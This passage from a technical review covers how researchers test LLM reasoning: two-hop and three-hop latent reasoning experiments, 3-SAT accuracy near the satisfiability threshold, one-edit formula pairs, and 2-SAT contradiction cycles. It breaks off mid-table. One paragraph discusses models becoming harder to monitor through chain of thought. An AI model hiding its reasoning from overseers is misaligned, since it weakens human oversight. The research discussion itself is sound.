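A model that answers immediately has to do all its reasoning in a single pass through its layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can take. Researchers use multi-hop questions, in which each fact is needed to look up the next, to measure how many steps it manages in practice. "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" takes two hops, from Russ to the spouse and from the spouse to the city. Like the chains in DeepRD, these questions have a known depth but no branches, so they test serial reasoning rather than search.

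The main difficulty is ruling out answers based on association. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" A model that has often seen her name near "United States" may answer correctly without working out the year. They therefore excluded questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in the training data.

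Invented facts offer stricter control. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) wrote 693 sets of facts about fictional people, their spouses and the spouses' birthplaces. They trained Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on these facts. For 450 of the sets, the training data also included two-hop questions with answers, so that the models could learn to combine facts. They then asked the models two-hop questions about the other 243 sets.

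The models recalled the individual facts almost perfectly and did well on two-hop questions when they could write out the steps. Without written steps, they did no better than chance.

The order in which the facts were stored doesn't seem to explain the failure. A model runs its layers from first to last, so it can't use a spouse's name to look up a birthplace if the birthplace is stored in an earlier layer than the name. But if facts were spread evenly across the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by chance, so accuracy should have been around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also trained Llama to store the first facts in earlier layers and the second facts in later ones, and it still failed.

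The same experiments showed that models can combine facts without writing out the intermediate steps in other conditions. They succeeded when both facts had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt, and when one of the facts was real. For example, after learning the invented fact that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite language. Balesni and colleagues warn that experiments with invented facts can therefore underestimate a model's ability, just as experiments with familiar facts can overestimate it.

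Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, went back to real facts but combined them in unusual ways. One question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon, two facts it is unlikely to have seen together. Greenblatt chose question types with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time.

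GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop questions correctly. The table shows results for two models from 2025, with and without filler, which meant counting from 1 to 300 after the question.

| Model | Two hops | Two hops with filler | Three hops | Three hops with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

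Filler gives the model more positions at which to compute in parallel, with the same number of layers. It can't hold intermediate results the way written reasoning does, because the text is the same for every question. The improvement therefore suggests that the number of layers wasn't the only obstacle for these models. Repeating the question several times helped about as much as filler.

No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions. If Gemini's accuracy had fallen by the same proportion from three hops to four as it did from two to three, Gemini would have answered about 19% of them correctly.

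The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because users can't turn off Gemini's reasoning. Greenblatt started the model's answer for it and marked any response that included reasoning as wrong. This may have lowered Gemini's score, but there is also a small chance that undetected reasoning raised it.

Recalling the facts seems to be a large part of the difficulty. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two- and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. With the facts in the prompt, the model only had to match text from one table to the next, and it could chain at least three of these lookups in a single pass.

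Smaller models can fail even when the prompt contains the facts they need. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test with seven short sentences: three people's birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question about someone's birth year. The models had up to 8 billion parameters and were trained on up to a trillion tokens. None reliably beat the guessing rate of one in three, although the largest transformers reached about 50% when the prompt contained no other text. All the models answered one-hop questions almost perfectly.

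Larger and better-trained models will probably manage more steps without writing them down. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when their base model predicts text more accurately (has lower perplexity). Some changes to the architecture also helped. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design that runs the same layers more than once. If so, it could take more dependent steps before writing each token.

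According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The length of a model's written work is therefore weaker evidence of its method. If a model can take only one or two steps silently, a short correct answer to a deep problem suggests a shortcut or a lucky guess. But a newer model may have done more of the required inference before it wrote anything.

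## Random 3-SAT across the satisfiability threshold

In a path-finding test, graphs that need more lookahead also have longer lists of links, which makes it hard to tell weak search from faulty lookup. Random 3-SAT partly avoids this problem. Raising the clause density always makes a formula longer, but a solver's work rises only up to the threshold and then falls. If a model's accuracy drops near the threshold and recovers beyond it, input length alone can't explain the pattern.

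Hazra, Venturato and colleagues ran this test on GPT-4 Turbo and five other models in *Can Large Language Models Reason?* (2024) and concluded that language models cannot truly reason. They repeated it on newer models in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025) and reported that one, DeepSeek-R1, showed signs of having learned to reason.

### Formulas and menus

Hazra and colleagues generated a pool of 60,000 random formulas with 3 to 10 variables and densities from about 1 to 11, so the largest had 110 clauses. A standard solver, MiniSat, labelled each formula satisfiable or unsatisfiable, and another program counted its solutions. The 2025 experiments used a random sample of about 5,000 formulas.

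The formulas were presented in two forms. One was a plain list of clauses, with numbers for variables. The other was a story about ordering food, in which each variable is a dish and each clause is a person. The clause (nachos ∨ ratatouille ∨ ¬pie) becomes "Jay likes nachos and ratatouille and dislikes pie", and Jay accepts any order that includes nachos or ratatouille or leaves out pie. The story form is unlikely to be in a model's training data.

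The question also came in two versions. The decision version asked only whether a solution exists, and the search version asked for a solution, or an empty answer if there was none.

In their 2025 paper, Hazra and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, all from 2024 or early 2025. They treated only R1 as a reasoning model. They chose it because its written reasoning is visible, which let them confirm that the model produced the text token by token, without an outside program organising the search.

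### Accuracy by density

In the search version, the four ordinary models did well at low and high densities, but their accuracy fell to about 10% around the threshold. Adding three solved examples to the prompt didn't help there. R1's accuracy also fell near the threshold, but it was still higher than the other models' accuracy in the easy regions.

GPT-4 Turbo probably scored low because it had trouble solving the problems, not because it misread the menu story. When Hazra and colleagues asked it only to translate each menu into clauses and passed those clauses to the solver MiniSat, nearly 100% of the answers were right at every density.

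R1 was nearly perfect on two easier kinds of formula, 2-SAT and Horn-SAT. On 2-SAT, the ordinary models' accuracy dipped around the satisfiability threshold, which for that problem is at a density of 1. In Horn-SAT, each clause has at most one unnegated literal, so propagation alone decides every formula. The ordinary models showed no clear pattern on Horn-SAT.

These two results are less impressive than they look, because only about 16% of the formulas in each pool were satisfiable. If the test sample had the same mix, a model that always answered "unsatisfiable" would have scored about 84%. By contrast, 67% of the formulas in the 3-SAT pool were satisfiable.

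### Accuracy by number of solutions

Hazra and colleagues also compared accuracy with the satisfiability ratio, the fraction of a formula's 2^n possible assignments that satisfy it, where n is the number of variables. A ten-variable formula with four solutions has a ratio of 4/1,024, so a random assignment has about a 0.4% chance of satisfying it.

On satisfiable formulas, the ordinary models were more accurate when the ratio was higher, both near the threshold and away from it. R1's accuracy stayed about the same whatever the ratio.

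R1's flat curve is stronger evidence that it searches than the other models' dip is evidence that they don't. The dip could have many causes, because density changes other things too, including the share of satisfiable formulas. The ratio comparison includes only satisfiable formulas, so a model gains nothing by answering "unsatisfiable" whenever the list of clauses is long. The comparison also separates guessing from search. A complete search always finds a satisfying assignment, while a model that tries five random assignments finds one 41% of the time when 10% of assignments satisfy the formula, and only 0.5% of the time when 0.1% do.

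Formula length may confound this comparison. A random formula with m clauses has an average ratio of (7/8)^m, so formulas with low ratios tend to be long. At a density of 4.2, the average is 6% for five variables and 0.4% for ten. The ordinary models may therefore have failed on low-ratio formulas partly because there were more clauses to keep track of. R1's flat curve also doesn't show what kind of search it used, since testing all 1,024 assignments one by one would produce the same curve as propagation and backtracking.

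In the decision version, R1 correctly recognised satisfiable formulas but often failed to find a satisfying assignment for them. A DPLL solver answers "satisfiable" only after it has found one. R1 must therefore have reached some of its correct answers without completing a search, perhaps by guessing from how easy the formula looked to satisfy.

### R1's written search

Hazra and colleagues read R1's reasoning and labelled the steps by hand to see how it solved the problems. On formulas given as clauses, R1 looked for clauses with a single literal and for variables that always appear with the same sign, which can safely be set to make those literals true. To choose its next guess, it counted how often each variable appeared and checked what a value would force. It then propagated the guess through the formula. When it met a contradiction, it identified the guesses that had caused it and went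 back to the most recent one.

Hazra and colleagues print one formula, with 10 variables and 30 clauses, that both R1 and GPT-4o wrongly classified as unsatisfiable. Making variable 7 true and the other nine false satisfies every clause.

GPT-4o went through the clauses in order and set a variable whenever a clause needed one. It made variables 10, 7 and 3 true and variables 4, 6, 5 and 9 false. Then it reached the clause

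(¬x₁₀ ∨ x₅ ∨ x₄)

which these values violate. It concluded that the formula had no solution, because changing any of the three variables would contradict an earlier choice. But the value of variable 10 was only a guess, and the first one it had made. If it had gone back, made variable 10 false and set the three remaining variables to false, it would have had a solution. Hazra and colleagues describe this as greedy search without backtracking.

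R1 went wrong on the same clause, but in a different way. It had made variable 10 false, 7 true and 9 false, and after backtracking to this point, it made variable 4 false. All four values match the solution above. It then wrote that the clause required variable 5 to be true, although the clause already held because variable 10 was false. Another clause, (x₄ ∨ ¬x₇ ∨ ¬x₅), requires variable 5 to be false here, because variable 4 is false and variable 7 is true, so R1's mistake creates a contradiction in a branch that contains solutions. R1 went on to consider other branches but stopped before finishing the search, writing that every path it tried had led to a contradiction.

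R1 made similar mistakes elsewhere. It sometimes overlooked a clause, such as when it checked 47 of 48, or treated a variable as still set after backtracking past it. It often stopped before covering every branch. Its search was less organised on the menu version, where it struggled to turn people's preferences into clauses. In one case with no solution, it accepted an order that left out naan. It had counted two people as satisfied because of the omission, but both of them liked naan.

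Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, found the same kinds of fault on other tasks, such as listing permutations and combining four numbers to make 24. They told models to write their reasoning in a fixed notation so a program could check each step. The models skipped parts of the search, returned to the wrong state when they backtracked, and repeated attempts that had already failed. One model repeated the same loop 90 times until it ran out of tokens.

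### What a written search can prove

A written search can prove that an answer is correct, however the model computed it. If the text covers every branch and each branch ends in a genuine contradiction, the formula is unsatisfiable.

The text a model writes is weaker evidence of how it reached its answer. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) describes small transformers trained on the steps that A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, took to solve mazes. The validity of the steps these models wrote was only loosely related to whether their solutions were right. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports that models trained on corrupted steps consistently wrote invalid steps but did better than models trained on correct ones. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), which used school arithmetic, the link between valid steps and correct answers weakened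 as problems needed more operations.

These models were trained for the experiment, so they show that a model's answers can be independent of the steps it writes, but not that R1's were. R1's mistakes suggest that its answers did depend on what it wrote. In the 30-clause example, its wrong verdict is what we would expect after it wrote a false contradiction and left branches unexplored. A better test would be to change one written value, let the model continue and see whether its answer changes.

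A model's use of search terms is also weak evidence that it is searching. Hazra and colleagues suspect that all the models had seen SAT material in training, because the models immediately used terms such as "DPLL" and "backtracking" when given clauses. A model could imitate this wording without keeping track of its guesses. A better test is whether the variable assignments return to their earlier state after the model writes that it will backtrack. R1's usually seem to have done so, but the paper doesn't count how often.

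Output length is also hard to interpret. R1 wrote more for longer inputs, while the ordinary models' output stayed about the same length. In a preprint of the 2025 paper, Hazra and colleagues found that R1 still wrote a lot at high densities, where a solver's work falls, because it tried several approaches before concluding that a formula was unsatisfiable. In the 2024 version, GPT-4 Turbo's output was longest near the threshold, where a solver's work also peaks, yet it solved only about 10% of the formulas there.

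### Why the conclusion changed

Hazra and colleagues argued in their 2024 paper that GPT-4 Turbo succeeded in the easy regions by exploiting statistical features. For example, prompts grew from about 500 tokens at low densities to about 1,200 at high ones, and a model could take a long prompt as a sign that the formula was unsatisfiable. Near the threshold, such features no longer predict satisfiability, so a model has to search. Hazra and colleagues doubted that larger models would do radically better there.

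A year later, they described R1 as a possible step change in reasoning ability. The formulas and the type of prompt were essentially the same, but the models had changed. None of the six models in the 2024 paper was a reasoning model.

The most useful comparison is between R1 and V3, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. V3 showed the same collapse as the other ordinary models. R1's improvement therefore came from training it to reason at length, which Hazra and colleagues attribute to reinforcement learning, and not from making the model larger. Their 2024 prediction about size was never really tested, though the preprint reports that accuracy generally rose with size among smaller models, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained on R1's output. Gemini 2.5 Pro, another reasoning model, also outperformed the ordinary models.

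The models had different token limits, however. V3 could write up to 8,000 tokens, while R1 could write up to 8,000 for its answer and another 32,000 for its reasoning. The difference may not have mattered much, since the ordinary models didn't write more for longer formulas, but Hazra and colleagues don't report a test with equal limits.

### Other explanations for the dip

Both papers treat the dip as a sign that models struggle when they need to search. But the explanation for why solvers slow down near the threshold applies to large formulas. In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026), MiniSat's median number of guesses on 75-variable formulas peaks near the threshold. With ten variables, even a hard formula takes little search. For ten variables, the expression that Pan and colleagues gave for their hand-built transformer allows about 140 written steps.

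The "hard region" is also difficult to define for such small formulas. Hazra and colleagues define it as the range of densities where random formulas are neither always satisfiable nor always unsatisfiable. But their pool contains unsatisfiable formulas from a density of 2.6 upwards and satisfiable ones up to a density of 11. Nearly half the formulas have seven variables or fewer, and so at most 128 possible assignments. Some formulas in the hard region have a satisfiability ratio of about 0.4, so a random guess solves them about 40% of the time.

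The mix of formula sizes also varies between densities. At a density of 4.25, the pool contains only formulas with four or eight variables, and at 4.3 only formulas with ten.

A rule that does no search can produce a similar dip. Suppose a model gives each variable the sign it appears with most often, but answers "unsatisfiable" whenever there are 60 clauses or more. The table gives this rule's estimated accuracy on formulas with ten variables. The figures for low densities are approximate because they treat the literals in a clause as independent.

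| Density | Clauses | Average number of solutions | Accuracy of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 269 | About 80% |
| 2 | 20 | 71 | About 45% |
| 3 | 30 | 19 | About 20% |
| 4.2 | 42 | 3.8 | About 8% |
| 6 | 60 | 0.34 | At least 66% |
| 8 | 80 | 0.02 | At least 97% |

The dip appears because solutions become scarce before "unsatisfiable" becomes a safe answer. The dip therefore fits Hazra and colleagues' explanation that the ordinary models relied on visible features of the formulas.

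A model that searches but makes mistakes would dip too. Lu and colleagues derive a formula for a searcher that sometimes misses a branch. If q is the chance of not missing the branch at each decision, d is the number of decisions and s is the number of solutions, then

chance of finding a solution = 1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^s

With ten decisions and a 10% chance of missing a branch each time, this searcher finds a solution 39% of the time if there is only one, 86% if there are four, and almost always if there are 19. On an unsatisfiable formula it is always right, because missing a branch can't create a solution. So its accuracy is high at low density, falls when solutions are scarce and recovers when there are none.

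A dip therefore can't distinguish a searcher that makes mistakes from a model that doesn't search. Performance on unsatisfiable formulas is more informative. In the decision version, the ordinary models often called unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable, which a searcher that only misses branches would never do.

R1's flat curve is puzzling. False contradictions and early stopping both make a searcher miss branches, so R1 should have done better on formulas with more solutions. Perhaps R1 rarely made these mistakes on formulas of this size, or the measurements were too uncertain to show a modest slope.

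Results on larger formulas suggest that the number of solutions does matter for reasoning models. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) describes a test on 960 random 3-SAT formulas with 4 to 15 variables. A quarter were at half the threshold density, a quarter at the threshold and a quarter at double the threshold. The last quarter were also at the threshold but had exactly one solution, so the number of solutions could vary while the density stayed the same.

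Overall, o3-mini solved 96% of the formulas, o1 89% and R1 81%, compared with 13% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model. The models did worst on formulas with a single solution. At the threshold, even the reasoning models' accuracy dropped significantly above ten variables, the largest size in Hazra and colleagues' test. Most models gained 10 to 15 percentage points when the researchers counted the best of five attempts, which means that many of the failures did not recur on every attempt.

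## Pairs of formulas that differ by one edit

A model's accuracy on random formulas depends partly on which answer it tends to give. Zhang, Chen and Chen found this in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* when they tested 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, the newest of which was GPT-5, from August 2025. They generated 320 random 3-SAT formulas at each of five densities from 3.5 to 5.5. Each formula had 75 variables, while Hazra and colleagues, who had reported a dip in accuracy near the threshold, used at most ten.

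Most of the models answered "satisfiable" for nearly every formula, whatever its density. Their accuracy was therefore near-perfect at a density of 3.5, where all 320 formulas were satisfiable, and close to zero at 5.0 and above, where almost none were.

Only GPT-5 roughly followed the solver's curve. Its share of "satisfiable" answers fell steadily as density rose, though the fall was more gradual than in the true share and came at higher densities. OpenAI's o1 answered "unsatisfiable" more often than the other leading models.

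The researchers also asked each model how many guesses and conflicts its search had taken. A solver's guesses peak near the threshold, but the models' reported numbers mostly stayed low or fluctuated. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku reported a sharp rise, and its verdicts didn't follow the solver's. A model's reported count of guesses is therefore poor evidence that it searched.

Other tests have found the same preference for "satisfiable". In *SATBench* (2025), a set of 2,100 word puzzles generated from formulas, the strongest model, o4-mini, got 65% of the hard unsatisfiable puzzles right, where guessing would get 50%. The researchers list "satisfiability bias" among the models' systematic failures. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (Sourav and Balwani, 2026) tested five open models. One of them, Llama3-70B, was right on 53% of satisfiable formulas and 16% of unsatisfiable ones. The true gap is probably wider,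 because a "satisfiable" answer counted as correct only if it came with a working assignment, while "unsatisfiable" needed no proof. When Llama3-70B wrongly answered "satisfiable", it checked candidate assignments more and searched for contradictions less in its written reasoning.

### Why balanced labels are not enough

An obvious fix is to use only densities at which both answers are common. *Natural Language Satisfiability* (2025), which tested models on sets of sentences instead of clauses, sampled only where 35 to 65% of problems were satisfiable.

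Balancing the labels stops a constant answer from scoring well, but subtler features of a formula can still help predict its label. Xu, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2012), in *Predicting Satisfiability at the Phase Transition*, generated 21,000 formulas with 100 to 600 variables at densities where half are satisfiable. They trained a classifier on 61 quickly computed features, none of which could solve a formula. Its accuracy was about 70 to 75% and was no lower on large formulas, although a good solver typically needed ten hours for one with 600 variables. Two features alone gave more than 65% accuracy. One was based on the ratio of plain to negated literals, and the other on a relaxed version of the problem that allows fractional values.

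A language model could pick up on cues like these. An experimenter can control for most of them by comparing two formulas that share the cues but have opposite answers.

### How to build a pair

The four-clause formula from earlier, (a ∨ b) (a ∨ ¬b) (¬a ∨ c) (¬a ∨ ¬c), is unsatisfiable. Changing the last literal from ¬c to c makes it satisfiable, since a and c can now both be true. The two formulas have the same variables and number of clauses, and differ in only one literal.

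Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, used such pairs to train a small neural network called NeuroSAT. They added random clauses to a formula until one of them made it unsatisfiable, then negated one literal in that last clause. This always makes the formula satisfiable again, because every assignment that satisfied the earlier clauses made all the literals in the last clause false, and so makes the negated one true. With 40 variables, each formula had about 1,000 literals, and the two formulas in a pair differed in one.

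Zhang, Chen and Chen started from complete unsatisfiable formulas instead:

1. Generate random formulas at densities from 3.5 to 4.0, check them with the solver MiniSat, and keep 70 unsatisfiable ones for each number of variables.
2. Negate one literal in a randomly chosen clause. If MiniSat finds that the formula is now satisfiable, use it as the twin.
3. If not, try replacing a literal with a different variable, and then try deleting a clause.
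4. Ask the model about each formula separately, and give credit only if it gets both right.

One of the three edits worked for every formula. *SATQuest* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the same scoring rule to discourage guessing, but keeps flipping literals until the formula becomes satisfiable, so the two formulas in a pair can differ in several places.

### The accurate differentiation rate

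Zhang, Chen and Chen call their score the accurate differentiation rate, or ADR:

ADR = (pairs with both verdicts right) / (all pairs)

Let s be the share of satisfiable formulas that the model judges correctly and u the share of unsatisfiable ones. Then

max(0, s + u − 1) ≤ ADR ≤ min(s, u) ≤ (s + u)/2

The last term is ordinary accuracy. The upper bound holds because a model can't get both members of a pair right more often than it gets either one right. ADR equals the lower bound if the model's errors all fall in different pairs. NeuroSAT, for example, was right on 73% of satisfiable formulas and 96% of unsatisfiable ones, so its ADR must have been between 0.69 and 0.73.

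| Strategy | Accuracy | ADR |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer "satisfiable" | 50% | 0 |
| Give both twins the same answer, based on a feature they share | 50% | 0 |
| Answer "satisfiable" at random 90% of the time | 50% | 0.09 |
| Flip a coin for each formula | 50% | 0.25 |
| Solve 20% of the pairs and answer "satisfiable" for the rest | 60% | 0.20 |

A model that answers "satisfiable" at random with probability p has an ADR of p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. A model that scores below 0.2 may therefore be unable to solve any of the pairs. ADR also doesn't rank models reliably in this range. The coin-flipper in the table has a higher ADR than the model that really solves one pair in five, and only their accuracy shows which model is better.

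Pairs would also help to test attempts to correct the bias. Sourav and Balwani took 52 unsatisfiable formulas that Llama3-70B had classified as satisfiable and prompted it to split the problem into cases and look for contradictions. It then got 44 of them right, compared with 6 when they asked it to try again more carefully. But they tried the new prompt only on unsatisfiable formulas, so a prompt that just made the model answer "unsatisfiable" more often would have produced the same improvement. Testing the prompt on satisfiable twins of these formulas would have shown whether this had happened.

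### Results by number of variables

On the smallest formulas, with 5 to 10 variables, ADR was close to 1 for the better models. From 25 variables upwards, every model except GPT-5 had an accuracy of around 50%, and ADR was often below 0.2, which suggests that the models could barely tell the two formulas in a pair apart. Reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek's reasoner still scored higher than the others. But with 70 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 0.15 and 0.35, so small differences between models mean little.

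GPT-5's ADR was 0.79 at 25 variables, or about 55 of 70 pairs, which is far above what guessing would give. A formula of that size has 33 million possible assignments, so GPT-5 can't have written them all out.

At 50 variables, GPT-5's ADR was 0.35, but only about 20% of the runs finished before timing out. The score must cover only finished runs, because counting unfinished runs as wrong would have limited it to about 0.2. That leaves at most about 14 of the 70 pairs, of which GPT-5 got about five right. Random guessing would do at least that well about a quarter of the time. The formulas GPT-5 finished were probably also easier than average.

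The fall from 0.79 to 0.35 is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5 reasoned worse on larger formulas. It clearly needed more time than it had, as we would expect of a model that searches. The expression for the length of a written search by Pan and colleagues' hand-built transformer gives 800 steps for 25 variables and 6,400 for 50, if it holds at those sizes.

Zhang, Chen and Chen repeated the test on 2-SAT, again with 70 pairs at each size. GPT-5 did well up to 50 variables, the largest size they used. DeepSeek's reasoner did well on small formulas but dipped at 25 variables, and Claude Opus 4 failed on almost every pair beyond 10. The researchers attribute the better results to 2-SAT being an easier problem, but its formulas are probably also shorter. At their satisfiability thresholds, random formulas with 50 variables have about 50 clauses in 2-SAT and more than 200 in 3-SAT. The comparison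 therefore can't show whether the models did better because 2-SAT needs less search or because they had less text to read.

They also built pairs from graph-colouring problems with 30 nodes, on which GPT-5 had an accuracy of 0.77 and an ADR of 0.60. A model that judges each formula correctly 77% of the time, with independent errors, gets both right 0.77 × 0.77 = 59% of the time, so the two figures describe the same performance on different scales. They instead take the gap as a sign that accuracy overstates reasoning ability.

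### Whether pairs remove superficial cues

According to Zhang, Chen and Chen, pairs eliminate superficial statistical cues, so a model can succeed consistently only by reasoning. This is nearly right for cues that depend on the whole formula. In a formula with 75 variables and 300 clauses, negating one literal changes only one of 900 literals. A rule based on length, density or the ratio of plain to negated literals will therefore almost always give both formulas the same answer and get one of them wrong.

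Local cues can still reveal the answer, because the edit may change the part of the formula that a model uses. Suppose an unsatisfiable formula contains eight clauses on the same three variables, one for each combination of signs. A model can answer "unsatisfiable" whenever it detects this pattern and "satisfiable" otherwise. Negating one literal in these clauses breaks the pattern, so if that makes the formula satisfiable, the model gets both formulas right without using any other clause.

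Selsam and colleagues showed that a network can learn this kind of rule. When they trained the same architecture on data in which every unsatisfiable formula contained a small contradiction, it learned to detect the contradictions instead of searching for a satisfying assignment.

This is a real concern because of how Zhang, Chen and Chen chose their formulas. Unsatisfiable formulas are rare at the densities they used, and at 75 variables their random sample of 320 contained none at a density of 3.5. A formula with so few clauses may be unsatisfiable because many of them involve the same few variables, which would make the contradiction small and easy to find. It could also be one of the rare, very hard exceptions that Gent and Walsh found. Zhang, Chen and Chen report their results by number of variables, not by conflicts or proof length, so we can't tell which kind they had. The mix may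 also change with size, because unsatisfiable formulas at these densities are much more common with only 10 variables.

Requiring each unsatisfiable formula to have a satisfiable twin one edit away narrows the selection further. Editing a clause can make a formula satisfiable only if deleting that clause would too, because the other clauses stay the same. A formula with two contradictions that share no clause therefore has no such twin. Dense formulas usually contain many contradictions, so one-edit pairs mostly test models on formulas that are only just unsatisfiable.

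### The same formulas as graphs and packing problems

A model that reasons about the constraints should give the same answer when a problem appears in another form. Zhang, Chen and Chen translated their pairs into two other problems to test this. The first was vertex cover, the problem of deciding whether a network has a set of at most k nodes that together touch every link.

In the textbook translation, each variable becomes two linked nodes, one for the variable and one for its negation. Each clause becomes a triangle whose corners are linked to the nodes for its three literals. The limit k is the number of variables plus twice the number of clauses, which is just enough to choose one node for each variable and two corners of each triangle. The link from the third corner must then be covered by the literal's node at its other end. The chosen literals therefore make every clause true, and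 a cover of at most k nodes exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

The second translation turned each formula into a 3D packing problem that has a solution exactly when the formula does.

| | Vertex cover | 3D packing |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict as on the formula, all models together | 75.3% | 80.2% |
| When the verdicts differed, the one on the formula was right | 73% | 53% |

The researchers interpret the agreement as evidence that models apply stable decision rules across representations, though they add that consistency is useful only if the model is also competent. A shared bias would produce the same agreement. A model that always answers "yes" gives matching answers on every problem. One that answers "yes" at random 86% of the time in both forms gives matching answers on about 76% of problems, and one that does so 89% of the time gives them on about 80%. Most of these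 models strongly preferred "satisfiable". On balanced pairs, when such a guesser's two answers differ, its answer on the formula would be right about half the time, which is close to the 53% for packing.

The vertex-cover disagreements are more informative because the verdict on the formula was right much more often, so the models had some ability on formulas that they lost when the formulas were translated into vertex-cover problems. Based on the figures in the table, their accuracy was about 11 percentage points lower on vertex cover. GPT-5's ADR at 25 variables fell from 0.79 to about 0.27, close to that of random guessing.

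This drop doesn't show that GPT-5 used a shortcut on the formulas, because the translation also makes the problem much larger. The textbook method turns a formula with 25 variables and 100 clauses into a network of 350 nodes and 625 links, from which the model must choose 225 nodes. GPT-5 may have searched the formulas soundly but lost track of the links in the networks. A fairer test would lengthen the formulas to match the networks by adding clauses that don't change the answer. It would also count how often a model gets both twins right in both forms, since a model can't raise that count by always giving the same answer.

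## 2-SAT formulas with a built-in implication structure

When two formulas differ by one edit, the experimenter usually doesn't know how large the contradiction in the unsatisfiable one is. In 2-SAT, the experimenter can choose the contradiction's size in advance, because every two-literal clause is equivalent to two implications from one literal to another.

### From clauses to arrows

The clause (a ∨ b) requires b to be true if a is false, and a to be true if b is false. We can draw this as two arrows, ¬a → b and ¬b → a. The arrows for all the clauses form the formula's implication graph, which has one node for each variable and one for its negation. Following the arrows from a literal is the same as assuming the literal is true and propagating the consequences.

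A 2-SAT formula is unsatisfiable exactly when some variable x has a route of arrows from x to ¬x and another from ¬x back to x. If both routes exist, x can't be true, because that would make it false, and it can't be false either.

If no variable has both routes, every variable has at least one value that doesn't lead to its opposite, and we can use these values to build a solution. Suppose that for x this value is true. We set x to true and follow all the arrows from it. This can't force both y and ¬y. Every arrow u → v has a mirror image ¬v → ¬u, so a route from x to ¬y implies a route from y to ¬x. Combined with the route from x to y, this would give a route from x to ¬x, which we have ruled out. Every clause containing a variable we have set now holds, and we can repeat the process with the remaining variables.

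Aspvall, Plass and Tarjan proved this rule and turned it into an algorithm in *A Linear-Time Algorithm for Testing the Truth of Certain Quantified Boolean Formulas* (1979). The algorithm groups literals that imply one another and returns "unsatisfiable" if a group contains both a variable and its negation. Otherwise it derives a solution from the order of the groups.

### Building a contradiction

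To build an unsatisfiable formula, we can start from a route that passes through a variable and its negation and then returns to its starting point:

a → b → c → ¬a → d → a

Each arrow becomes one clause:

(¬a ∨ b) (¬b ∨ c) (¬c ∨ ¬a) (a ∨ d) (¬d ∨ a)

If a is true, then b and c must be true, which violates the third clause. If a is false, then d must be true, which violates the last clause.

Adding variables to the route makes the contradiction larger. A cycle of m clauses has m − 1 variables, so its density is just above the 2-SAT threshold of 1. As with the earlier four-clause formula, removing any clause makes the formula satisfiable, so a resolution proof takes at least m − 1 steps. The bound is 4 steps for this example and 99 for a cycle of 100 clauses.

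The amount of search doesn't grow with the length of the cycle. A solver can guess a value for any variable in the cycle, and propagation alone will refute both that value and its opposite. Because one guess and two conflicts are always enough, these formulas test long propagation with almost no search.

### Five families of formulas

Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, built a test from such cycles and four other families of 2-SAT formulas.

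| Family | Answer | Construction | What the experimenter can vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction cycle | Unsatisfiable | A route from a literal to its negation and back | Length of the cycle, and how it splits into the two routes |
| Equivalences | Satisfiable | Some variables are free, and each of the others must equal a free variable or its negation | Ratio of free variables to the others |
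| Backbone | Satisfiable | Pairs such as (x ∨ a) (x ∨ ¬a) freeze some variables, and the remaining clauses have either no negations or only negated literals | Share of frozen variables, and the density and sign of the remaining clauses |
| Bridge | Satisfiable | One group of clauses has no negations, another has only negated literals, and a single clause links them | Relative size of the groups, density, and the position of the linking clause |
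| Copies | Same as the original | A formula together with a copy of itself that uses new variable names | Number and arrangement of copies |

Each formula appeared in six fixed wordings, such as rules about which rooms are lit ("room 1 is lit or room 2 is dark") or which guests attend a party. Each setting had 10 formulas, which made 60 prompts. The models had to say whether a solution existed and, if so, give one.

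The researchers tested seven open models from late 2024 and 2025, with 14 to 120 billion parameters. All except Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct are reasoning models.

### Accuracy on contradiction cycles

The table gives the share of correct verdicts at four of the seven cycle lengths. The last two columns give the shares of wrong verdicts and of responses with no usable verdict, averaged over all seven lengths. The final column equals 100% minus the average shares of correct and wrong verdicts.

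| Model | 5 clauses | 20 | 50 | 100 | Wrongly "satisfiable" | No usable verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 100% | 97% | 82% | 77% | 11% | 0% |
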